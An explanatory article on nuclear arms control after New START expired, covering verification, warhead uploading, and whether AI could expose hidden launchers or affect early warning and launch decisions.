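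The rules on information were more elaborate. Twice a year, each side gave the other a full account of its missiles, launchers and bombers and where they were. Between those exchanges, it notified the other side when, for example, a missile moved to another base or went out of service. The two sides also exchanged some telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight. Inspectors could arrive at short notice up to 18 times a year to check the declarations, with up to ten visits to bases with deployed weapons and up to eight to places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design.

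Satellites can't replace that count. They can see silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. A few counts a year go surprisingly far. If a country secretly puts extra warheads on a fraction f of its missiles, and inspectors pick missiles at random, the chance that n counts catch at least one of the altered missiles is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If inspectors counted the warheads on ten missiles a year from a force of 500, they would have an 89% chance of detecting cheating on 100 missiles within a year. If only 25 missiles were altered, the chance would be 40% by the end of the first year and 79% by the end of the third. At two extra warheads per altered missile, the larger breach would hide 200 warheads and the smaller one 50. The real odds were somewhat lower because some inspections went to bomber bases. Inspections were still good at ruling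 out a breach big enough to matter, but they could take years to catch a small one.

The third function, predictability, came from having a ceiling and believing that the other side was under it. Missiles take a decade or more to develop, so planners have to guess what they will face when a new one enters service. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries planned their modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed New START's levels. For instance, American plans gave Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the current land-based force, a single warhead. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, described the result as "really strong, mutual predictability" in a comment collected by Russia Matters.

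Officials from both countries met in the Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle technical complaints. Russia, for example, objected for years that it could not confirm that the altered American submarine tubes and bombers were permanently out of nuclear use. A committee of specialists can keep a complaint like that a routine technical matter.

### How the limits came apart

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first two agreements on strategic weapons in 1972. SALT I limited long-range missile launchers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles, because a country has a reason to build more missiles if its rival can shoot some down. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Later, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation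 aircraft over each other's territory.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and Open Skies in 2020. Russia left Open Skies the following year. New START was then the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces.

Verification under New START broke down before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia used a rarely invoked clause to exempt all of its sites, as Korda (2023) recounts in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies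 openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine, though he promised to respect the treaty's caps. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States then did the same.

| Function | What provided it | When it ended | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The limits of 1,550, 700 and 800 | February 2026 | A Russian pledge, on condition that the United States also stays within the limits |
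| Information | Inspections, data exchanges, notifications, telemetry | Inspections in 2020, the rest in 2023 | Each side's own satellites and other sensors |
| Predictability | The ceiling together with the information | Weaker from 2023, gone in 2026 | Budgets, announced programmes, outside estimates |
| Channel for disputes | The Bilateral Consultative Commission | Idle by 2023, gone in 2026 | Crisis links and military contacts |

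### Diplomacy since the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year, until February 2027, without verification, if the United States did too. President Donald Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, but American officials later denied that any such deal existed.

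The main obstacle to a new treaty is disagreement over who should join, and each government sets a condition that another rejects. Washington wants China included. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that China's arsenal has grown from "the low 200s to more than 600" warheads since 2020. China refuses because its arsenal is far smaller, and says the United States and Russia must make cuts first. Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too. Both are reluctant, for much the same reason as China.

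Russia and China also no longer accept keeping nuclear talks separate from other disputes, as the talks often were during the Cold War. Russian officials have asked for a broad improvement in relations first. China suspended its talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed on 22 May 2026, when its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced after four weeks of negotiation that he would not put the final document to a vote. By then the draft had little substance left. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that a single regional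 dispute also caused each of the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. On that account, the failure is weak evidence about the effects of New START's lapse. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does oblige its members to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race, and the two largest nuclear powers are not negotiating.

Meanwhile, a dispute over nuclear testing has grown. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is the one that tests nuclear weapons, using many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, others thought it meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the secretary of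 defense did not resolve the confusion.

The day after New START expired, the American official in charge of arms control, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out nuclear explosive tests and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected the charge. Small tests are hard to detect, especially in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. On 30 September 2026 the United States exploded conventional charges in a cavity in Nevada to imitate this effect. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, says the aim was to improve detection of the kind of test that China is alleged to be conducting.

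Nobody can settle the accusation with an on-site inspection, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would allow inspections of suspected test sites, has never entered into force. The United States is among the countries that signed it without ratifying. As of October 2026, Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi.

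Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, in the highest-level meeting on nuclear weapons since the treaty's end. They issued a short declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. Three of its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supply and the immunity of state officials. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and made no commitment to limit weapons.

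The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) compares this unfavourably with a January 2022 statement by the same three countries, Britain and France, which contained the same sentence about nuclear war but also expressed a wish to make progress on disarmament. The five have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results. The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), is a little more hopeful, because joint language from these three leaders is rare and might lead to something more substantial.

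Events since then support the more pessimistic reading. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon. According to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he added that any agreement would have to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. That would make a deal harder to reach. At the Doha Forum, Lavrov doubted that reviving the old agreements would be useful and again brought up the British and French arsenals, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*. The December issue of the Arms Control Association's journal reported that there were still no negotiations in any format.

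### Planning without a count

A planner who can't count the other side's warheads has to plan for a range. The top of the range depends on how many stored warheads the other side could load onto its existing missiles and bombers, a step specialists call uploading. The Federation of American Scientists published these estimates as the treaty expired. The timing for American land-based missiles comes partly from its 2023 article, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*.

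| Force | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Months at least; several years to refill 50 empty silos |
| US submarines | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | Many months, as each boat returns to port in turn |
| US bombers | About 500, beyond some 300 already at their bases | Days or weeks for weapons at the bases |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | Constraints similar to the American ones |
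| Russian submarines | 200–300 | Constraints similar to the American ones |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Relatively quick |

These are physical maximums, and the Federation thinks a full upload is highly unlikely. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads can't fire a small salvo, so commanders would lose options. Putting live weapons on bombers also exposes the weapons to accidents and theft.

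*Life after New START* (2026), on the analyst Pavel Podvig's blog russianforces, gives the maximum number of warheads the United States could deploy as about 3,500, compared with the treaty's limit of 1,550. Some of that increase comes only from the treaty's counting rules, which counted each bomber as one warhead. But on the Federation's figures, American missile warheads alone could still nearly double, from about 1,370 to about 2,670.

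Russia's missiles could hold 600 to 700 more warheads than they are thought to carry. If an American planner wrongly assumes that none of these extra warheads are in place, American forces may be too small in a war, whereas wrongly assuming that all of them are in place wastes money. Wasting money is a much less serious mistake, so planners tend to assume a number near the top of the range. Russian planners reason the same way.

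The result can be a race that neither side wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both have 1,500 warheads and want only to match each other, but neither can tell the other's total to within 200. To be safe, each builds to the other's total plus 200. Both then have 1,700 after one round and 2,100 after three. More accurate counts would make each increase smaller. Real governments build more slowly, because warheads compete with other spending and because parity may not be the aim. According to Podvig's blog, Russia hardly needs more warheads.

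Putting several warheads on one silo missile can weaken crisis stability, as in the earlier example of two states with 100 missiles each, though more warheads don't by themselves make war more likely. Putting three warheads on each American silo missile would make that force stronger but also a better target, and would give a president more reason to launch it on warning.

Missing information can also do harm faster than that. Suppose several submarines return to port early. They might be there for repairs, extra warheads, or war preparations. Notifications used to rule out some of the bad explanations, and asking the commission could rule out others. Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026) warns that, without sustained dialogue, each of the big three could misread the others' modernisation or routine activity as preparation for escalation. Each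 country also has to guess about its rivals' new AI systems.

### What the critics get right

The treaty's expiry in February 2026 ended the legal limit on the two sides' weapons, along with a framework for restarting inspections and data exchanges. Many people doubt that the expiry changed much, and they have a strong case when it comes to information. By then there had been no inspections for almost six years and no data exchange for three.

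The two sides could still monitor each other in the meantime. American officials used national technical means, without inspections, to judge with high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits. Podvig argues on his blog that the United States knows as much about Russian forces as it needs to, and that verification matters largely as a sign of how serious a state is about its obligations.

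But the same American assessments left it unclear whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. Officials thought it was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. That uncertainty is tolerable when a small excess is the worst anyone suspects, but less so when hundreds of extra warheads would be legal and much of the work of adding them would take place inside closed silos and submarine tubes. Knowledge from the last inspections also gets older every year. So the loss of inspections probably matters more now than it did in 2023, when both sides still said they were under a cap.

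DiNanno objects instead that New START covered the wrong weapons. He called Russia's lead in tactical warheads an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, and he wanted China's growing arsenal addressed too. He is right about both gaps. China's absence also made the ceiling more of a constraint on Washington, which had to deter two large nuclear powers with a force limited by a treaty with only one of them. According to Podvig's blog, there is close to a consensus among American specialists that the arsenal should grow, with China as a leading reason.

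This is a better argument for a wider treaty than for no treaty. Ending the limits on Russia did not limit China, and an American build-up aimed at China also threatens Russia. On Gottemoeller's account, the cap protected the United States because Russia could add warheads sooner. She warned the Senate that Russia had never stopped putting several warheads on its missiles, so it might well win the early part of a race and could "sprint away" while the United States was still preparing.

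Some doubt that the treaties did much, because countries sign them when relations are good and arsenals may shrink at such times anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), credits arms control with allowing the enormous cuts since the Cold War, but its graph of falling stockpiles doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the treaties rather than the Soviet collapse. The rewired bombers and closed submarine tubes are better evidence of a smaller effect. Those changes made sense only as a way to satisfy the treaty's counting rules, so the ceiling did constrain what the United States deployed.

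It is also unclear whether arsenals will grow at all, and so far they do not seem to have grown. In late September 2026, DeCamp wrote in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the treaty expired. He gave no source, and no government has published numbers that would confirm this. The United States has kept the option open. Soon after the expiry, its Air Force said it was ready to put more warheads on land-based missiles and restore the nuclear role of all its B-52s, but there was no official decision to expand, according to *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*, from the Bulgarian outlet Dir.bg. Congress has permitted the B-52 change without requiring it, and has put $62 million towards reopening the submarine tubes.

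Eight months of apparent restraint is mildly reassuring, but we would see roughly the same thing if both sides were preparing to upload warheads, because most of that work takes many months. The quickest change, loading bombers, would be fairly visible to satellites, but extra warheads on a submarine's missiles would not be. The absence of any sign is therefore stronger evidence against a rush than against a slow, quiet increase. Before the treaty expired, a post on Podvig's blog described a middle course, in which Washington would neither expand its forces nor promise not to, and called it not very likely. The United States appears to be following that course now. The same post predicted that Russia would keep its pledge for a year and then, in February 2027, reluctantly announce that it had to follow the United States.

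### What survives

The United States and Russia still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures agreed during the Cold War, as the European Council on Foreign Relations notes. They notify each other before launching certain missiles, so that a test is not mistaken for an attack. Each also has a nuclear risk reduction centre, staffed around the clock and linked to the other's. On 11 September 2001, American officials used this link to assure the Kremlin that the sudden rise in their forces' readiness was not aimed at Russia. On the day New START expired, the two countries also agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021.

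China has fewer such links. It has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States, though it voluntarily notified Washington of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with a three-way notification agreement and a Chinese risk reduction centre. These would replace part of the lost channel and a little of the lost information. However, a crisis link is useful only if the other side answers, and neither measure would limit weapons.

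A partial ceiling may also be possible without a treaty. China could load every launcher it has and probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States, Russia and China could therefore all promise to respect that limit without giving anything up at first. The Arms Control Association proposes something stricter, a freeze on the size of nuclear forces and a pledge to add no warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check a limit on launchers fairly well, perhaps with help from AI tools. They would be much less useful for checking a pledge about warheads, and the first rumour of cheating would strain that pledge.

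The expertise behind the treaties is also declining. Funding cuts have hit the State Department, the American agency that manages nuclear weapons and non-proliferation work, and the office that oversees US intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this leaves the United States less able to carry out a new agreement even if relations improve enough to sign one. Inspectors have had no practice at Russian or American missile bases since early 2020.

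## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces to a first strike

New START limited how many launchers Russia and the United States could deploy, but it didn't restrict their efforts to find each other's launchers. A second strike depends largely on weapons that the enemy can't find. If AI made them much easier to find, a rival might think it could destroy them all in a first strike. Fearing this, the weaker side might scatter its launchers, build more of them, or plan to fire them sooner. A crisis could then turn into a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

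Part of this argument predates current AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that new technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Their summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists hardening, concealment and numbers as three ways to keep weapons safe. Hardening has lost much of its value because missile navigation and guidance have improved. They estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. For two warheads that succeed or fail independently, the chance rose from 17% to 99%. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so protecting them now depends more on concealment, which AI threatens.

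### Twenty launchers

Suppose a country keeps all its nuclear missiles on 20 mobile launchers, one missile each, and an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability q. On average, 20(1 − q) launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is q²⁰.

| q | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About one in a million |
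| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

A disarming strike therefore has to be nearly perfect. To have even odds of destroying every launcher, the attacker needs a q of about 96.6%, and q is the combined chance of finding a launcher, tracking it until the weapon arrives, and destroying it. If each step works 95% of the time, q is only 86%, about three launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is 5%. AI helps mostly with finding and tracking. The defender can also buy more launchers. At a q of 90%, going from 20 launchers to 40 cuts the chance that none survives from 12% to 1.5%.

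This calculation assumes that the launchers' fates are independent, but launchers of one type share radios, support vehicles and crew habits, so a single discovery could expose them all. Suppose q is normally 50%, but there is a 10% chance that the attacker has secretly made such a discovery, perhaps by breaking the launchers' radio codes, and that this raises q to 99%. The average q is still only about 55%. If the launchers' fates were independent at that average, the chance that none survived would be about six in a million. With the shared weakness, it is about 8%, and doubling the number of launchers lowers it only to about 7%. Adding a second kind of force, such as submarines, would protect the country much better, because a method for finding lorries rarely works on submarines.

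Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. One cheap countermeasure that fools the attacker's software could save most of the launchers, and the attacker might not find out until after firing.

### Finding launchers on land

AI is well suited to searching for missile launchers among the many lorries on a country's roads. Suppose there are 20 launchers among 100,000 lorries of similar size, and a classifier run on satellite images detects 95% of launchers but also flags 1% of ordinary lorries. It finds 19 launchers and raises about 1,000 false alarms, far too many for an attacker with a few hundred warheads to strike. Suppose the attacker then adds a second source with the same error rates, such as intercepted radio signals, and keeps only the vehicles that both sources flag. If the two sources' errors are unrelated, the list shrinks to 18 launchers and about 10 false targets. This reduction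 in false targets is the main attraction of combining sources, known as data fusion. But both sources would flag a dummy launcher that transmits fake radio signals, so the second source adds very little against such decoys.

A launcher can also move while the missile is in flight. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of roughly 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, covering that area takes at least 44 warheads, or nearly 900 for all 20 launchers. If the last satellite pass was an hour before the attacker fired, the area is nine times larger. Launchers that keep to roads are easier to hit, and an attack with missiles that arrive in 15 minutes needs only a quarter as many warheads. A weapon that received new target data in flight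 would largely avoid the problem, but only if sensors tracked the launcher continuously.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, works out what it would take to track launchers continuously with radar satellites. He designed satellite constellations, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and modelled attacks on an equal and a weaker adversary. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Cheaper satellites would weaken his cost argument, but not his argument that several countermeasures would defeat the system and that these cost little or already exist.

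Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that American radar satellites could track China's DF-31 launchers continuously. He still did not think the launchers were certain to survive, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by hitting a wider area.

Smaller countries have less room to hide their missiles. CSIS, a Washington research centre, describes North Korean missile bases as small, mostly mountain sites that keep their launchers in underground facilities, often in narrow dead-end valleys. The tunnels hide the launchers from satellites, but a tunnel entrance can't move, so an attacker who knows where it is can watch it or try to block it.

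In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press expect a modern search to go better because radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing have improved, though they concede that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer. Those attacks showed that fairly cheap conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces, but the targets were at known, fixed sites, so the war has not shown whether mobile missiles are now easier to find.

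### Finding submarines

During the Cold War, the United States came much closer to solving this problem than most outside experts realised. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how it used undersea microphones to detect Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away. This was possible because sound waves at a certain depth in the ocean bend back and forth and travel very long distances with little loss. The detections showed American attack submarines and aircraft roughly where to look. An attack submarine could then follow its target, sometimes for a whole patrol. At least three times in 1970, American submarines collided with the Soviet ones they were following. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

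Early Soviet missile submarines were easier to track because their missiles had a short range, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. Russian and Chinese submarines now stay closer to home, in waters that their own ships, aircraft and mines can defend. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

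Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He gives two main reasons. First, software can't fully make up for a quieter submarine in a noisy sea. Any detector that catches more faint signals also raises more false alarms, and the range at which submarines can hear each other seems to be shrinking despite better processing. Searchers therefore rely more on active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound that can reveal the searcher. Second, new sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean. He thinks they will protect submarines in defended waters before they help anyone hunt there.

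This is most convincing for the United States, whose submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres. It is less convincing for China. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged China's Type 094 missile submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. China has had 15 years to improve, but Stefanick still describes Chinese and Russian submarines as easier to detect than American ones. India may sometimes have one armed missile submarine on patrol, and an adversary that successfully trailed it could destroy India's whole nuclear force at sea.

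Public reassurance that nuclear forces are well hidden also deserves some distrust, because a country that can find its rival's forces has reason to keep quiet about it, since publicity would help the rival hide them. In the 1950s, many analysts at RAND assumed that the United States could not locate Soviet air bases. Meanwhile, as Long and Green recount, American intelligence was finding Soviet military sites by interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns of a similar "tyranny of consensus" about new technologies. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked, because finding the targets was only one of several obstacles. MacDonald and Stefanick rely mainly on orbits, countermeasures and the behaviour of sound in water, which outsiders can check fairly well, although outsiders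 can't check whether someone has stolen a patrol schedule.

### Decoys and deception

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. AI can help hide launchers as well as find them. For example, it could help decide where to put decoys and how to move them so that they look convincing. If a country adds 80 decoys that an attacker can't tell from its 20 real launchers, an attacker with enough weapons for 50 targets destroys only half the real launchers on average, even if it never misses.

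Image classifiers also make mistakes that people don't. A printed pattern on a car's roof, or on the ground around it, can make a detector trained on aerial photographs miss the car. Such a pattern is easier to design for someone who knows how the detector works, and an attacker who learns of the pattern can retrain the detector. But the pattern only has to work on the day of the attack. The attacker is also short of relevant training data. It may have thousands of images of launchers on exercises but none of launchers hiding in a nuclear war, when crews may do things they have never done in view of a satellite.

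Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report on AI and nuclear risk, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could increase uncertainty in war, because states can use it to deceive an enemy's sensors and software. An attacker might have less confidence in its data, even with more of it than ever.

The most recent group of technical studies also suggests that the side hiding its forces has the advantage. In *The end of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) introduces papers on whether machine learning, small satellites, cyber weapons and quantum technologies threaten mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can ruin the other even after being attacked. He concludes that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". That conclusion concerns rivalry between major powers, so it is less reassuring for Pakistan or North Korea.

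Much more capable AI might change the balance between hiding nuclear forces and finding them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some writers worry such AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even superintelligence. Present evidence can't settle this. If both sides had such systems, the hider's AI would presumably be about as resourceful as the seeker's. It would be more dangerous if, for a long period, only one side had them and its rivals knew this.

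### How many survivors are enough

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low probability that one weapon survives could be enough to deter an attack. By that standard, the country with 20 launchers is fairly safe at a q of 90%, because at least one launcher survives 88% of the time. The argument is convincing in peacetime, when the attacker can avoid any risk from those missiles by doing nothing, but it is weaker in a crisis, when a leader may believe that doing nothing is risky too.

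Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to fire all 20 missiles, and q the chance that a first strike destroys any given launcher. A leader who wants to minimise the number of missiles that land expects 20p to land after waiting and 20(1 − q) after striking first. Striking first looks better once p exceeds 1 − q, which is only 10% when q is 90%. But a leader who thinks one nuclear hit is as intolerable as twenty compares p with the chance that at least one launcher survives, so p would have to exceed 88%. If q rises to 99%, the two thresholds fall to 1% and 18%. The calculation leaves out every other reason not to start a nuclear war, but it shows why people disagree about imperfect tracking, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to limit damage and hardly at all to someone who thinks no gain could justify losing one city.

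Missile defence makes a first strike more likely to succeed by stopping some of the missiles that survive it. If defences stop each surviving missile half the time, a q of 90% has the same effect as 95%, and the chance that no missile lands rises from 12% to 36%. Ten surviving missiles could overwhelm defences that might stop two, so defences add most to a strike that has already nearly succeeded. This is why Wu was concerned about a new American interceptor, which he expected to contribute to three layers of defence against China's long-range missiles.

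Lieber and Press argue that American counterforce weapons could deter wars, discourage an enemy from using nuclear weapons in a conventional war, and save lives if deterrence fails. They also oppose further arms reductions, because each cut leaves an attacker with fewer targets while sensors and conventional weapons keep improving. The launcher arithmetic supports this objection for small forces, where going from 40 launchers to 20 makes a large difference. It gives much less support for opposing modest cuts to the American or Russian arsenals, which have hundreds of launchers of several kinds. Lieber and Press acknowledge that counterforce weapons may also provoke arms races and dangerous deployments.

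### Real and feared vulnerability

A force is really vulnerable if an enemy could destroy it, and feared vulnerable if its owner believes an enemy could. Beliefs about vulnerability are enough for the argument about stability, a point Geist and Lohn made about tracking systems that work badly. The true value of q matters once someone attacks, or if it changes what either side believes.

Overrating an attacker's ability to track hidden forces can lead either side to strike first. The attacker may start a war because it expects little retaliation, and then suffer a great deal. The defender may fire early because it fears being disarmed, even if the enemy could never have done it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire. Vulnerability doesn't push a state to fire early if the state doesn't know about it. America's success in trailing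 Soviet submarines did not lead to a nuclear war, though the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land, so it was never close to losing its whole nuclear force.

The uncertainty Geist describes therefore makes an attacker less sure of success, which helps, but it doesn't reassure a defender. The defender can see a rival's satellites and AI companies but not how well the rival can track hidden forces, and has good reason to assume the worst.

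There is direct evidence that states fear losing their nuclear forces to a first strike. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), some Chinese strategists agreed with Western scholars that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in such a strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. They also point to Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which names drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. At least for the larger arsenals, the evidence that states fear for their weapons is stronger than the evidence that anyone could destroy them all. It is harder to say how much of the fear comes from AI, because China's worries already existed in 2018 and concerned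 American missiles, sensors and defences in general.

States can respond to the fear in ways that make war less likely. Quieter submarines, better decoys and a mix of launcher types all lower q without making anyone fire sooner, but they are slow and expensive. Planning to launch earlier is faster and cheaper, so it will appeal most to poorer states and to any state already in a crisis. Scattering launchers also lowers q, but it may look to a rival like preparation for an attack.

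A conventional war could create the same pressure without anyone planning a disarming strike. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) describes how foreign navies could use conventional forces, including uncrewed vessels, to track and attack Chinese missile submarines. That might push China to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. An American commander hunting only Chinese attack submarines might still threaten the missile submarines in the same waters. The United States could reduce the danger on its own by keeping its anti-submarine forces out of those waters, but would then have to leave some of China's attack submarines alone.

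## Warning, time pressure and human control of launch decisions

A state that plans to launch its missiles before an attack can destroy them depends on its warning system being right and on its leader having time to question the warning. AI could affect both. It could help detect an attack, prepare the leader's options, or carry out the launch. Armed forces have more use for AI in detection and advice than in carrying out the launch.

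### What AI does in nuclear command today

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that many nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning. China appears to be building a network of satellites and radars that feeds joint command posts. Some of these sensors are designed to spot stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. The command posts are an obvious place for data-fusion software, though Su and colleagues say that nothing yet links AI directly to the project. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has said that China can already retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. India has reportedly been negotiating to buy a long-range warning radar from Russia. So some states are preparing to react faster, whether or not they use AI to do it.

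Much less is publicly known about how AI might prepare options. In the United States, Strategic Command and the regional commands choose targets, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. In India, an executive council advises a political council, which alone can authorise nuclear use. Software could rank targets or summarise intelligence at any of these stages.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) maintains that they are spending heavily on AI, but not for nuclear decisions. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned such decisions. Kimball gives no example from inside a nuclear command system, and the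 study could have missed work on nuclear decisions, because a military is unlikely to put its most secret projects out to public tender. The two sources may also mean different things, since a program that summarises intelligence for nuclear planners is a tool in nuclear command but doesn't decide anything.

There is no public evidence that any state lets AI order a launch. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s. By most accounts, it could pass launch orders to the missiles if an attack had cut off the leadership, but a few officers in a bunker still had to act. SIPRI notes that Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A person would presumably still decide to send it, but the reason for sending it might disappear while it was at sea.

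### Why most alarms would be false

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one alert period in 100,000 contains a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the quiet periods. Over 100,000 periods, it raises about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm is real about 1% of the time. If p is the share of periods with an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

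dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Better classifiers could help a lot. Cutting false alarms tenfold, from about 100 to 10, would raise the chance that an alarm is real from about 1% to 9%. More importantly, it would remove 90 occasions on which someone could make a terrible mistake. Detecting every real attack without reducing false alarms would leave the chance that an alarm is real at about 1%. A designer who fears missing an attack may still lower the system's alarm threshold to catch more. Su and colleagues count this fear, especially about stealthy and precise weapons, among the pressures to adopt AI faster and more widely.

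The invented numbers overstate how often attacks happen. If an alert period lasted an hour, one attack in 100,000 periods would mean about one every eleven years, but no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place. Without any real attacks, nobody can measure how reliably a system would detect one. Engineers have to train and test their systems on peaceful missile launches and on simulated attacks, which include only what the designers thought of.

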